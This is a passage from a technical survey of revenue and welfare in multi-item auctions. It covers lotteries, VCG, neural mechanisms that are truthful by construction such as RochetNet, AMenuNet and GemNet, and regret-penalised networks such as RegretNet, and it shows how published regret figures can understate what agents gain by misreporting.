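The seller wants to earn something from the (1, 0) buyer without drawing the (3, 3) buyer away from the more expensive pair. If item 1 is offered at 1, the (3, 3) buyer could gain 2 by taking it, so the price of the pair has to fall to 4. Offering half a chance of item 1 instead would give that buyer a gain of only 1, the same as buying the pair at 5. With a single item, the seller could withdraw the cheap offer and charge more to the buyer who values the item more. Here, withdrawing it would not let the seller charge more for the pair, because the (3, 3) buyer could still gain 1 by buying item 2 at a price of 2.

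Fractional probabilities in a trained network therefore don't indicate a violation or unfinished training, but they do require the assumption that the agent can't predict the draw. Suppose the seller charges 1 if the lottery delivers item 1 and nothing otherwise, for an average price of 0.5. A (3, 3) buyer that knew it would win the draw could claim to be (1, 0) and gain 2 instead of 1.

In the example, the (3, 3) buyer is indifferent between all three offers, and revenue-maximising rules typically leave some types indifferent in this way. If a learned network overprices the pair by 0.01, that buyer's regret is only 0.01, but if the buyer misreports to get one of the other offers, the seller receives 2 or 0.5 instead of 5.01. Average regret can therefore be tiny while the reported revenue is far from what strategic agents would pay. To fix this, Hart and Reny suggest discounting every price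 by the same small percentage. The most expensive offers then fall in price by the largest amount, so agents that were indifferent prefer them.

Lotteries can also be necessary when the items' values are independent and identically distributed. If each value is 1, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, the best rule earns 3.39 on average and the best rule without lotteries earns 3.33. Menus can be long even for small problems. In another of Hart and Reny's examples, each item has six possible values, and the only optimal rule has 11 outcomes. In one outcome, the buyer pays about 2.6 for a 2.7% chance of item 1 and a 2.9% chance of item 2. For some continuous distributions the optimal menu is infinite, and *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) adds that it may even be uncountable. A network with a fixed number of menu entries can at best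 approximate such a rule.

### Richer agents can pay less

With one item, truthfulness implies that an agent with a higher value never pays less, so revenue cannot fall when values rise. Both results can fail with two items. In Hart and Reny's example, the buyer's values are (1, 1) with probability 1/4, (1, 2) with probability 1/4 and (2, 3) with probability 1/2. The revenue-maximizing rule sells item 1 for 1, item 2 for 2 and the pair for 4, with ties going to the more expensive offer. Its expected revenue is 2.75.

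Now let one buyer in twelve have values (2, 2) instead of (1, 2). Where it used to buy item 2 for 2, it now prefers item 1 for 1, which gives it a gain of 1. Hart and Reny prove that the seller cannot do better by changing the prices, so the most it can earn falls to 2.67, although no buyer's values have fallen. (The pair costs more than the two items bought one by one, so the seller must also prevent a buyer from making two separate purchases.)

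A simpler version applies to agents that need only one of two machines. If their values are (1, 1) or (1, 3) with equal probability, the seller earns 2 on average by charging 1 for the first machine and 3 for the second. If (1, 3) rises to (2, 3), the seller has to lower the second price to 2 and earns only 1.5 on average. *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* (2026) describes a related but different effect in markets where prices have to balance supply and demand.

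So a mechanism can be perfectly truthful even if payments fall as reports rise. Hart and Reny also identify two kinds of menu for which payments cannot fall this way, if ties go to the seller. The first kind has no lotteries and sets prices only by the number of items. The second has *submodular* prices, which means that adding an item to a bundle costs less the more the bundle already contains. The optimal menu for the two uniform values is of both kinds.

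Ben Moshe and colleagues show that ruling out payments that fall as an agent's values rise could greatly reduce the seller's revenue, even though such payments look odd and are hard to explain to users. With $k$ items, a rule under which higher values never pay less earns at most $k$ times the revenue from selling the items separately, and at most $k$ times the revenue from selling them only as a bundle. When an agent's values for different items depend on each other, the highest possible revenue can exceed either of these revenues by any factor.

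A small example shows where the extra revenue comes from. Most buyers have no use for either item. One in ten values only item 1, at 10, one in a hundred values only item 2, at 100, and one in a thousand values each item at 500. If the seller prices the items separately, the best prices are 10 and 100, and revenue is 2.11. Selling only the pair earns at most 1.11. But with prices of 10 for item 1, 100 for item 2 and 510 for the pair, the seller earns 2.51, because buyers who value both items pay 510 instead of 110. Hart and Nisan prove that the gap has no limit by adding ever rarer types with higher values, each with its own lottery. Values for compute could plausibly be related in this way, since an organisation with a huge project will probably put a high value on both processors and memory.

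### The best rule may be too hard to compute

To find the best rule by linear programming, the seller has to list every type. A single buyer with 20 items and two possible values for each has about a million types, and the program needs about a trillion constraints to stop each type from imitating any other. Giannakopoulos and Hahn recount complexity results showing that there is probably no efficient method in general, even with one buyer. The hardness result for three bidders and one item had a different cause, which was correlation between bidders.

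These results concern finding the best rule, not checking or running a given one. A menu can be truthful and easy to use without being optimal.

### Requiring DSIC can cost revenue

For one item and independent agents, the best DSIC auction earns as much as the best BIC auction. *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (Yao, 2016) gives an exact solution for a two-item case in which the best BIC auction earns more. Two agents bid, and each agent's value for each item is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Selling the items separately earns 3, and selling them only as a pair earns 2.8125. The best DSIC auction earns 3.125, and the best BIC auction earns 3.1875, or 2% more.

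Under the DSIC rule, if one agent reports (1, 1), the other may buy both items for 3. Otherwise each item costs 2. The BIC rule differs in only two situations. If both agents report (1, 2), or both report (2, 1), each gets a 50% chance of receiving both items for 1.5. The DSIC rule would sell only the item they value at 2 and collect an average of 1 from each. In return, an agent that reports (2, 2) pays 3.75 instead of 4 when the other reports (1, 2) or (2, 1).

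Suppose an agent with values (2, 2) learns that the other agent has reported (1, 2). It gains 0.25 if it reports honestly. If it also reports (1, 2), it pays 1.5 for a 50% chance of getting items worth 4, so it gains 0.5 on average. Against an opponent that reports (2, 1), the same lie would reduce its gain by 0.25. These two opposing reports are equally likely, and the lie makes no difference against any other report, so it has no benefit on average. The rule is exactly BIC, but it has a regret of 0.25 for some reports.

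In the two-item, two-value cases that Yao solves, DSIC and BIC revenue are equal only if selling the items separately is optimal. Jiang and colleagues describe this family as the only setting with several bidders and several items that has a known exact formula. A DSIC policy that earns slightly less than a BIC benchmark may already be the best possible, and a supposedly DSIC policy that matches the benchmark may earn the extra revenue by violating DSIC.

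### Welfare: the VCG mechanism

An operator that wants welfare is much better off. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is truthful and maximises welfare for any number of items. Valuations need not be additive, so an agent may need two machines together and have no use for one alone. The mechanism chooses the allocation $a^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges agent $i$

$$p_i = \max_a \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(a) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} \hat v_j(a^*),$$

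where $\hat v_j(a)$ is the value that agent $j$ reports for allocation $a$. The first term is the most that the others could have had without agent $i$, and the second is what they actually get. The agent's utility is therefore

$$v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(a^*) \;-\; \max_a \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(a).$$

The agent cannot influence the last term. The first two terms add up to total welfare, calculated from the agent's true value and the others' reports. The mechanism maximises this sum if the agent reports truthfully, so the agent cannot gain by lying.

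For example, agent 1 needs both machines A and B and values the pair at 10. Agent 2 values A at 6, and agent 3 values B at 5. The best allocation gives A to agent 2 and B to agent 3, for a welfare of 11. Agent 2 pays 10 − 5 = 5 and agent 3 pays 10 − 6 = 4, so each gains 1.

As in the experiment on agent service markets, which used these payments, honesty is guaranteed only if the allocation is exactly optimal. Finding the optimum is NP-hard when agents bid on bundles, as Pham, Vaze and Chin (2025) note in *Advancing Differentiable Economics*, so a large provider would use an approximation or a trained network. Suppose it goes through the bids from highest to lowest and accepts each one whose machines are still free. It then accepts agent 1's bid and achieves a welfare of 10, which is 91% of the optimum. If it also uses this procedure to compute the payments, things go wrong for all three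 agents:

- Agent 1 owes 11 − 0 = 11 for machines worth 10 to it, and would have done better to bid nothing.
- Agent 2 gets nothing if it is honest. If it bids 11 for machine A, it wins, agent 3 gets machine B, and agent 2 pays 10 − 5 = 5 and gains 1.
- Agent 3 also gets nothing if it is honest. If it bids 11 for machine B, it wins, agent 2 gets machine A, and agent 3 pays 10 − 6 = 4 and gains 1.

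In each case, the lie leads the procedure to the better allocation. More generally, if the first term of an agent's VCG payment doesn't depend on its own report, the agent gains from a lie exactly as much as the lie increases welfare, again counted from its true value and the others' reports. Its regret therefore can't exceed the amount by which the allocation falls short of the optimum. But if a network comes within 1% of the optimum on a pool worth 1,000, an agent might still gain as much as 10, which could be more than its whole task is worth.

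If the provider already knows which machines the agents need, only their values are private. The procedure is monotone in each bid, so critical payments make it truthful. Agent 1 then pays 6, because it would lose machine A to agent 2 if it bid any less.

Another option is to change the objective but still optimise it exactly. *Affine maximisers* multiply each agent's reported values by a fixed weight, add a fixed bonus to certain allocations and adjust the VCG payments to match. They remain truthful for any positive weights and any bonuses chosen in advance. For instance, a bonus of 0.5 for leaving a single item unsold has the same effect as a minimum price of 0.5. Pham and colleagues mention these rules as a way to earn more than VCG, although their own networks for bundles are only approximately truthful.

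VCG can raise very little money. If agents 2 and 3 each valued their machine at 10, neither would pay anything, because the other alone would create as much value as agent 1. The provider would give both machines away even though agent 1 had offered 10 for them. An owner can also cause such an outcome deliberately by bidding under two names.

### Simple rules with a guarantee

An operator that wants revenue from several items can settle for a simple truthful rule that guarantees a share of the optimum. In *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (2012), Hart and Nisan compare separate and bundled sale using a distribution in which an item's value is at least $r$ with probability $1/r$, for every $r \ge 1$. Every price from 1 upwards therefore earns exactly 1. Two independent items earn 2 when sold separately. Sold as a pair at a price of $P$, they earn $2 + 2\ln(P-1)/P$, which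 reaches 2.557 at a price of about 4.59, or 1.2785 times the revenue from separate sale. Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove that this ratio is the worst case for two items with independent and identically distributed values, so selling two such items separately always earns at least 78% of the optimum.

With several items, selling them separately or as a single bundle can each do badly. For 100 independent items with values uniform on [0,1], separate sale earns 25 on average. The total value is usually close to 50, so a bundle priced at 44 earns about 43. Bundling does worse when value is rare and concentrated. Suppose three independent items are worth 10, 100 and 1,000 with probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, and nothing otherwise. Separate sale earns 3 on average, while the bundle earns at most about 1.1 at any price.

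The better of the two methods avoids both failures. For a single buyer with additive, independent values, Giannakopoulos and Hahn show that the optimum is at most 2.5 times what this better method earns, for any number of items. They also construct a case in which it is 2.19 times as much. The guarantee has improved quickly. It stood at a factor of 6 in 2014 and 5.2 a year later, and in 2026 a group at Google obtained 3.52 with a system of AI agents that found the proof autonomously. The other guarantees for independent values are:

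| Rule | Optimum is at most | With 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sale | $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ times its revenue | 2.93 times |
| Bundle only | $m + 1$ times its revenue | 11 times |
| Bundle only, identically distributed values | 2.5 times its revenue | 2.5 times |

Both methods are truthful and easy to compute, so they are a sensible minimum standard for a learned policy. If a network earns less than the better of the two, there is little reason to check it.

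The guarantees also imply upper limits on revenue, but these are often too loose to detect a violation. With two uniform values, the limit of 2.5 times the bundle's revenue is 1.36, which is more than the items' average total value of 1. The sharper ratio for two identically distributed items gives a limit of 0.639. A policy with reported revenue above this cannot be truthful, but one with 0.6 would pass, even though no truthful rule earns more than 0.549. Bounds computed for the particular distribution are much closer to the optimum. When a buyer's values for different items depend on each other, no guarantee of this kind exists, because the optimum can exceed the revenue of both methods by any factor.

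## Policies that are truthful by construction

Every truthful rule is equivalent to a menu of options that the agent's own report cannot change, so designers can build networks that produce only such menus. Honesty is then optimal whatever weights training produces, and nobody has to search for profitable lies. Poor training can still reduce revenue or welfare. Each of these designs also has a drawback, and an auditor still has to check that the deployed code meets the proof's assumptions.

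### Menus for one agent

The simplest design is RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues built for a seller with several items and one agent. The network is a list of entries. Entry $j$ gives the agent item $k$ with probability $w_{jk}$ and costs $t_j$, so an agent with values $v$ has utility

$$u(v) = \max\{0,\; \max_j\,(w_j\cdot v - t_j)\}.$$

Training adjusts the probabilities and prices to raise average revenue. The zero is a permanent entry that gives nothing and costs nothing, which ensures individual rationality. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the rule meets Rochet's condition for truthfulness at every stage of training.

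The menu below has three entries. The last column shows what each is worth, after payment, to an agent with values of 0.7 and 0.5.

| Chance of item 1 | Chance of item 2 | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

An honest report gets the agent the second entry. If the agent claims 0.7 for both items, the policy calculates gains of 0.45 and 0.50 and selects the third entry, which is worth only 0.30 to the agent. If it claims 0.3 for both, it gets nothing. Every report leads to one of the three entries, and the honest report leads to the best one. The argument would still hold if training had set the second price to 0.1 or to 10.

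Gradient-based training needs outputs that change smoothly, but the choice of the best entry can switch abruptly. RochetNet therefore trains with a *softmax*, a weighted mix of all entries in which an entry's weight grows exponentially with its gain. After training, the policy chooses the single best entry.

With a menu of 1,000 entries, RochetNet trained in under ten minutes and came very close to the known optima. For two items with values uniform on [4,7] and [4,16], it earned 9.779, compared with an optimum of 9.781. For ten items with uniform values, it earned 3.459, barely more than the 3.457 earned by setting a single price for the whole bundle.

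MenuNet (Shen, Tang and Zuo, 2019) also learns a menu for one agent. Dütting and colleagues describe it as extending RochetNet to more general settings, including agents with nonlinear utility.

Both designs work for several agents only if the goods can be copied. A seller of dataset access can show every agent the same menu, but the operator of a compute pool cannot, because two agents may choose the same machine.

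### Affine maximisers

Affine maximisers avoid such conflicts because, like VCG, they choose one allocation for all agents at once. A network can learn their positive weights $w_i$ for the agents and their bonuses, or *boosts*, $\lambda(A)$ for each allocation $A$ on a fixed list. The rule selects the allocation $A^*$ with the highest score,

$$\sum_i w_i b_i(A) + \lambda(A),$$

where $b_i(A)$ is the value that agent $i$ reports for $A$. Agent $k$ pays

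$$p_k = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\max_A\Big(\sum_{i\ne k} w_i b_i(A) + \lambda(A)\Big) - \Big(\sum_{i\ne k} w_i b_i(A^*) + \lambda(A^*)\Big)\Big].$$

The proof of truthfulness is the same as for VCG, with the score, divided by $w_k$, in place of welfare.

For example, agent 1 values machine A at 0.6 and machine B at 0.2, while agent 2 values them at 0.5 and 0.7. Agent 1 has a weight of 1 and agent 2 a weight of 0.5. The list contains three allocations:

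| Allocation | Boost | Score | Score without agent 1 | Score without agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to agent 1, B to agent 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| B to agent 1, A to agent 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Nothing sold | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first allocation wins. Agent 1 pays 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, and agent 2 pays (0.80 − 0.60)/0.5 = 0.40. VCG would choose the same allocation but charge them 0.50 and 0.20, so the boost and the weight raise revenue from 0.70 to 0.85.

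Earlier affine maximisers put every possible allocation on the list. With three agents and ten items, that is more than a million allocations. Duan, Sun and colleagues present AMenuNet in *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*. It learns a list of at most 1,024 allocations (some of them lotteries), along with the weights and boosts. The network computes all of this from public information about the agents and items, and the rule uses the bids only when it picks from the list.

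AMenuNet's short list of allocations can lower revenue and welfare by leaving out good ones, but it doesn't affect truthfulness. AMenuNet searches the list perfectly, and agents cannot influence what is on it. In the earlier example with two machines, the greedy procedure made lying profitable because it searched all allocations imperfectly. With three agents, ten items and uniform values, AMenuNet earned 5.59, compared with 5.31 for selling each item in its own Myerson auction and 5.00 for VCG.

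Roberts proved in 1979 that if a DSIC rule can select at least three outcomes, and each agent may attach any values to those outcomes, the rule must be an affine maximiser. The second condition fails in an auction with additive valuations, because agents care only about the items they get themselves and must value a set at the sum of its items' values. With fewer possible types, there are fewer misreports to deter, so more rules are truthful.

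MyersonNet, another network by Dütting and colleagues, produces such rules for a single item. It passes each agent's bid through a learned increasing function, gives the item to the agent with the highest result and charges the critical payment. Suppose the function squares agent 1's bid and leaves agent 2's unchanged. Agent 1 then wins with a bid of 0.8 against 0.6, because 0.64 exceeds 0.6, and pays $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.775. This auction is DSIC, but no affine maximiser reproduces it, because the boundary between the bids at which each agent wins is curved here and always straight in an affine maximiser.

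An affine maximiser also has to use a single weight for each agent across all items, but the best auction may need to favour agent 1 for one item and agent 2 for another, depending on how their values are distributed.

The revenue lost by restricting policies to affine maximisers is hard to measure, because a trained affine maximiser may earn much less than the best one. With a single agent, the restriction rules out no menu, since an affine maximiser can reproduce any menu by setting each option's boost to minus its price. Yet on the two items with values uniform on [4,7] and [4,16], AMenuNet earned 9.622, which is 1.6% less than RochetNet, so that loss must come from training.

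### Menus that depend on the others' reports

Any truthful auction can be expressed by giving each agent a separate menu computed from the others' reports, but with such menus two agents may choose the same item. For example, suppose two agents are each offered the same item at half the other's bid. If they value it at 0.8 and 0.45 and bid truthfully, agent 1's price is 0.225 and agent 2's is 0.4, so both want to buy it.

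If the operator tosses a coin and charges only the winner, agent 1 can avoid the toss by bidding 1. Agent 2's price then rises to 0.5, so agent 2 no longer wants the item. Agent 1 gets it for certain and gains 0.575, instead of half that amount on average. Agent 1's report doesn't change its own menu, but it does affect whether agent 1 receives what it chose. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) rejects scaling down conflicting allocations for this reason.

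The solution is to change the prices until no conflicts remain. In the example, charging each agent the other's full bid achieves this and produces the second-price auction. For larger auctions, GemNet first trains two networks per agent, neither of which receives that agent's own report. One sets the item probabilities in the agent's menu and the other sets the prices. Training rewards revenue and penalises promising the same item to more than one agent, but conflicts remain in up to 0.5% of test cases.

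The next step removes conflicts on a grid of possible reports. With two agents and two items, the grid has 100 × 100 points for each agent. The procedure fixes agent 2's report at one grid point, which also fixes agent 1's menu, and goes through agent 1's 10,000 reports. Each of these may change agent 2's menu and therefore its choice, which determines the entries that agent 1 can still have. A mixed-integer program finds the smallest price changes to agent 1's menu that make agent 1 prefer an available entry to every unavailable one at each of its reports. The program's yes-or-no variables record which available entry is best at each report. A solution always exists, because the program can price everything so high that agent 1 takes nothing. The procedure repeats this for each of agent 2's grid points and, if there are more agents, for each agent in turn.

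Solving each program naively took about 2.7 hours, so solving all 10,000 in sequence would have taken about three years. Wang and colleagues skip grid points without conflicts, keep most choices unchanged, allow only price increases, and use a coarser grid where the network changes slowly. This leaves 3,527 programs that take about one second each.

Agents can also report values between grid points. For such reports, the auction computes the menus from the actual reports and adds the price changes from the nearest grid point. The proof that no conflicts arise there relies on *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a network's output can change. If no input moves by more than $d$, no output moves by more than $L \cdot d$. The argument has two steps:

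1. With a grid spacing of $\varepsilon$, every report lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of a grid point in each value. Between the two, the agent's own values, the item probabilities and the prices can each change only a little, so the gain from any entry changes by at most some amount $s/2$. If the best entry at the grid point beats all others by $s$, it is still the best nearby.
2. The probabilities in the chosen entries also drift, by at most $L\varepsilon/2$ for each of the $n$ agents. If the choices at the grid point use up at most $1 - nL\varepsilon/2$ of each item, they use at most all of it nearby.

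The first step requires too large a margin. The program is supposed to enforce the published margin $s$, which is larger than the grid spacing, between the best entry and every other entry at every grid point. But raising one value by one grid step changes the gap between two entries by at most the spacing, so an agent's choice could never switch from one entry to another. With a spacing of 0.01, for example, an agent that should start buying an item at 0.405 is only 0.005 away from indifference at both 0.40 and 0.41. The program would have to price the item so that the agent always buys it or never does. However, the constraint that keeps most choices as they were contains no margin as printed, which probably explains why the method still finds useful prices.

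Agents still have no reason to lie as long as each receives the entry it prefers. The published proof does not establish whether these entries are always compatible between grid points. The proof could be repaired by listing every entry that each agent might choose anywhere in a grid cell, and requiring that no combination of them would give the same item to two agents. This would probably reduce revenue slightly, since prices would have to rise wherever two agents are close to buying the same item.

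The problem doesn't arise if every possible report is on the grid. In Yao's family of auctions, each value is one of two numbers, so the grid can include them all. GemNet matched the known optimum in all four tests with two agents. In one of these tests, values were 3 with probability 0.3 and 7 otherwise, and GemNet earned 12.74 while AMenuNet earned 10.29. A minimum price of 7 on each item earns 2 × 7 × 0.91 = 12.74, and an affine maximiser can impose that price with a boost for unsold items, so the difference isn't due to a limit of affine maximisers as a class.

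With two agents, two items and uniform values, GemNet's revenue is 0.878 in the paper's table but 0.898 in its text. AMenuNet, a trained affine maximiser, earned 0.863, and RegretNet, which only penalises regret in training, earned 0.908. For three agents and three items, the paper again has two figures for GemNet, 1.675 and 1.655, both above AMenuNet's 1.632. GemNet therefore seems to earn more than AMenuNet, though the exact difference is uncertain.

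The grid also limits the size of the auction. Wang and colleagues report results for up to eight agents and up to ten items, but not both at once. With ten items, a regular grid with only ten points per value has ten billion points for one agent. An auditor should ask which grid the operator used and how many of its points the programs covered.

### Bundles and advertising feeds

GemNet handles additive valuations and agents that want only one item. If agents value items in combination, even a menu for a single agent is difficult to learn, because 150 items form about $10^{45}$ bundles. *BundleFlow* (2025) learns such menus without listing the bundles. Each entry has a price and a starting distribution, and a shared function turns random draws from that distribution into bundles. Training first fits the function, then holds it fixed while adjusting the starting distributions and prices. With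 50 to 150 items, the menus earned between 1.11 and 2.23 times as much as simpler ones.

The policy is truthful only if it correctly calculates what each entry's mix of bundles is worth to the agent. If the code estimates this from a few random draws, it may select the wrong entry.

Advertising platforms that mix advertisements with ordinary posts have a different problem, because how often users click on an advertisement depends on what surrounds it. *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an advertisement for outdoor equipment right after a friend's hiking post. If the advertiser bids more, a ranking network may move the advertisement up the feed and away from the post, where it gets fewer clicks. The advertiser's allocation then falls as its bid rises, so by Myerson's theorem no payments can make this ranking truthful.

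In the main test, a feed has 24 places for 18 posts and six of ten advertisements, which allows about $10^{26}$ feeds. MIRT uses a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to generate a list of 32 to 512 candidate feeds without using the bids. It then selects the feed on the list with the highest welfare according to the bids, and charges VCG payments calculated over the list. MIRT is therefore an affine maximiser with equal weights, and its boost is the value of the posts to the platform.

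A good list has to contain a suitable feed for many different sets of bids. Training therefore rewards the welfare of the best feed on the list, averaged over eight random sets of bids. This worked well in simulations:

| Method | Truthful | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 32 random feeds | yes | 27.2 |
| 32 feeds from a simple ranking | yes | 30.7 |
| CGA and NGA (earlier networks) | approximately | 31.1 |
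| MIRT, 32 feeds | yes | 32.1 |
| Search that uses the bids directly | no | 32.2 |
| MIRT, 256 feeds | yes | 32.5 |

With CGA and NGA, advertisers could gain up to 10% of their utility by lying. But CGA collected more money in this test, 3.26 per feed compared with 2.76 for MIRT with 256 feeds. All of the data were synthetic, and MIRT had the correct click rates, which a real platform would have to estimate. If an estimate is wrong, the feed that the rule ranks best for an honest advertiser may not be the best one for it.

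### What an auditor still has to check

The proofs above apply to the rule as published. The checks below are for the code that runs it, and most of the examples use the three-entry menu from the start of this section.

- *The code must select the single best entry.* If an operator deploys the softmax from training, lying may pay. Let each entry's weight be proportional to $e^{\kappa \times \text{gain}}$. With $\kappa = 10$, an honest agent with values of 0.7 and 0.5 receives a mix worth 0.325, but if it claims values of 1 and 0, it receives a mix worth 0.342. With $K$ entries, no lie gains more than $\ln K/\kappa$. For 1,000 entries and RochetNet's $\kappa$ of 1,000, this is 0.007. An affine maximiser must also find the exact best allocation without each agent, because the payments depend on it.

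- *An agent's report must not affect its own menu.* This is easy to test. The auditor changes one agent's report, keeps everything else fixed and compares the two menus, which must be identical to the last digit. For an affine maximiser, the list, weights and boosts must not change either. Leaks can occur outside the network. If the code divides all reports by the largest one before passing them on, the highest bidder influences its own prices. The same happens if a platform generates new candidate feeds because it dislikes the results for the current bids, or if the "public" information about an agent includes its past bids. An owner with two accounts can also use one to change the other's menu, and this test would not reveal it.

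- *Rounding must come before the choice.* If the code chooses by exact prices but bills rounded ones, an agent may gain up to one rounding step by lying. Rounding the menu first and then choosing avoids this. Rounding probabilities is more dangerous. If the code turns the half chance of item 2 into no chance at all, the agent with values of 0.7 and 0.5 pays 0.6 for item 1 alone and gains only 0.1. By exaggerating its value for item 2, it would get both items and gain 0.3.

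- *Conflicts need a rule that the agents cannot exploit.* For a policy like GemNet, the auditor should test many reports between grid points, especially where agents are about to switch entries, and count how often an item is promised twice. The auditor should also read the code that handles such cases. If it cancels or splits purchases depending on the reports, it brings back the problem with the coin toss. A machine that breaks down after the agents have chosen can trigger the same code.

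- *The agents' values must have the assumed form.* Suppose an agent needs both items, values the pair at 1 and has no use for one alone. An additive policy gives it no way to say so. If it splits the value evenly and reports 0.5 for each item, it receives the second entry, which completes the pair only half the time, and loses 0.1 on average. If it reports 0.5 and 1, it gets both items and gains 0.1. With only one agent, the operator can avoid the problem by publishing the menu and letting the agent choose for itself.

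## Measuring what an agent could gain by misreporting

The design of many learned policies does not guarantee truthful reporting, so their designers penalise regret, the amount an agent could gain by misreporting, during training and then publish the regret that remains. They estimate it with a program that searches for profitable lies, so the published figure is only a lower bound. For one well-known network, a better search found regret 71 times as high.

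### How RegretNet learns

The usual starting point is RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues designed for auctions with several agents and several items. It consists of two networks that each receive the reports of all agents.

The *allocation network* computes a score for every agent and item. A softmax turns the scores for each item into probabilities that add up to 1, with a fictitious extra agent taking the probability that the item stays unsold. The *payment network* sets the fraction, between 0 and 1, of its allocation's reported value that each agent pays. If an agent reports values of 0.8 for item 1 and 0.4 for item 2, and gets a half chance of item 1 and all of item 2, its allocation is worth 0.8. With a fraction of 0.75, it pays 0.6. An honest agent therefore never pays more than the expected value of its allocation, so individual rationality holds whatever weights training produces.

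Truthfulness has no such protection, because an agent's own report affects its price. RegretNet therefore looks for profitable lies throughout training. For each agent in a batch of 128 sampled type profiles (one type for every agent), the program starts from some misreport $v_i'$ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the agent's true utility fastest:

$$v_i' \leftarrow v_i' + \gamma\,\nabla_{v_i'}\, u_i\big(v_i;\,(v_i', v_{-i})\big).$$

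The learning rate $\gamma$ sets the length of each step and is 0.1 here. After 25 steps, the program takes the utility gain from the final misreport as the agent's regret. It also stores the misreport so the search can resume from it when the same batch comes up again.

The program then adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the *augmented Lagrangian* loss

$$-\,\text{revenue} \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,\text{regret}_i \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \text{regret}_i\Big)^2,$$

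where revenue and regret are averages over the batch. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the price of regret in units of revenue. Suppose a change in the weights would raise revenue by 0.01 and one agent's regret from 0 to 0.004. With a multiplier of 1, the penalty is about 0.004 and the change is worthwhile. With a multiplier of 5, the penalty is 0.02 and it isn't. Every 100 batches, the program adds $\rho$ times the measured regret to each multiplier, so the price keeps rising until the search no longer finds profitable lies. In effect, training pursues revenue early on and truthfulness later.

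After training, Dütting and colleagues search much harder for profitable misreports. They draw 10,000 new type profiles, start from 1,000 random misreports for each, take 2,000 steps from every start and keep the best result.

### Variants

Later networks change the architecture, the search or the loss:

- *ALGnet* replaces the search during training with a second network, which learns to produce profitable misreports while the auction network learns to make them unprofitable.
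- *CITransNet* uses a transformer and also takes in public information about the agents and items.
- *RegretFormer*, by Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, uses attention layers, the main component of transformers. The order in which agents and items are listed makes no difference to it, and one network can handle auctions of different sizes.

RegretFormer also has a simpler loss. The designer sets a *regret budget* as a share of revenue, and a single multiplier rises when the measured regret exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. Ivanov and colleagues tested both RegretFormer and RegretNet with a budget of 0.1% on three agents and ten items with values uniform on [0,1], and report revenue of 6.121 for RegretFormer and 5.59 for RegretNet.

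*Accelerating Automated Auction Design using Sufficiency of Local Incentive Compatibility* (Okada, 2025) cuts RegretNet's training time by about 80% by taking only one gradient step from the honest report when searching for profitable lies. This relies on Carroll's theorem that, if valuations are additive and the set of possible types is convex, a rule under which no small lie is profitable has no profitable lies.

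The theorem requires the gain from small lies to be exactly zero, but training only makes it small. Suppose a policy always gives an agent an item and charges a tenth of its report. An agent with a value of 0.8 gains 0.08 by reporting zero. A single gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the report to 0.79, for a gain of 0.001. For three agents and ten items, the network Okada trained using one-step misreports had a regret of 0.0061 under a full search, compared with 0.0022 for a normally trained RegretNet.

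### How a search misses the best lie

The half-price auction from the first section, in which the winner pays half its own bid, shows how a gradient search can go wrong. If one agent values the item at 0.3 and the other bids 0.4, an honest bid loses and gains nothing. A bid just above 0.4 wins at a price of about 0.2, so the agent's regret is 0.1.

A search that starts below 0.4 never moves, because small changes in the bid make no difference there. A search that starts at 0.62 moves down, because lower winning bids are better. With a learning rate of 0.1, it drops by 0.05 per step, to 0.57, 0.52, 0.47, 0.42 and then 0.37, where it loses the item and gets stuck. If the program uses only the final bid, it reports a regret of 0. With a learning rate of 0.001, the search has only reached 0.47 after 300 steps, and the program reports a regret of 0.065.

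A trained network's outputs change steeply instead of jumping, but the same difficulty arises when searching for the most profitable misreport. Long steps can overshoot a narrow peak in the agent's gain, short steps may not reach it in time, and a search that starts in the wrong place may climb a lower peak.

### Searching the same networks again

There is no agreed standard for these searches. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists between 1 and 1,000 starting points for the four networks. The paper tests each network with the search settings of the others, using the designers' own code for three of them, with three agents, ten items and uniform values. The last row of the table gives the results of the paper's own search.

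| Search | Learning rate | Starts | Steps | RegretNet | ALGnet | RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's settings | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.00162 | 0.00478 | 0.01059 |
| ALGnet's settings | 0.001 | 300 | 300 | 0.00040 | 0.00156 | 0.14402 |
| RegretFormer's settings | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00155 | 0.00389 | 0.00517 |
| Guided search | – | 11 or 251 | – | 0.00162 | 0.00473 | 0.36580 |

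RegretNet's own figure held up. ALGnet's regret was about three times what its own settings had found. RegretFormer's rose from 0.00517 to 0.144 under ALGnet's settings and to 0.366 under the guided search. (Ivanov and colleagues had published 0.00179 for this auction. The figure of 0.00517 is what You and colleagues measured with RegretFormer's original settings.)

The highest of three uniform values is 0.75 on average, so ten items can create an average total value of at most 7.5. RegretFormer collected 6.18 of this in revenue, which leaves each of the three agents an average utility of at most 0.44. If RegretFormer's regret of 0.366 is an average per agent, as is usual, an agent could raise its utility by more than 80% by lying. For RegretNet, the same calculation gives a gain of at least 0.25%. In their conference abstract, You and colleagues conclude that RegretFormer's high revenue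 probably results from the violations.

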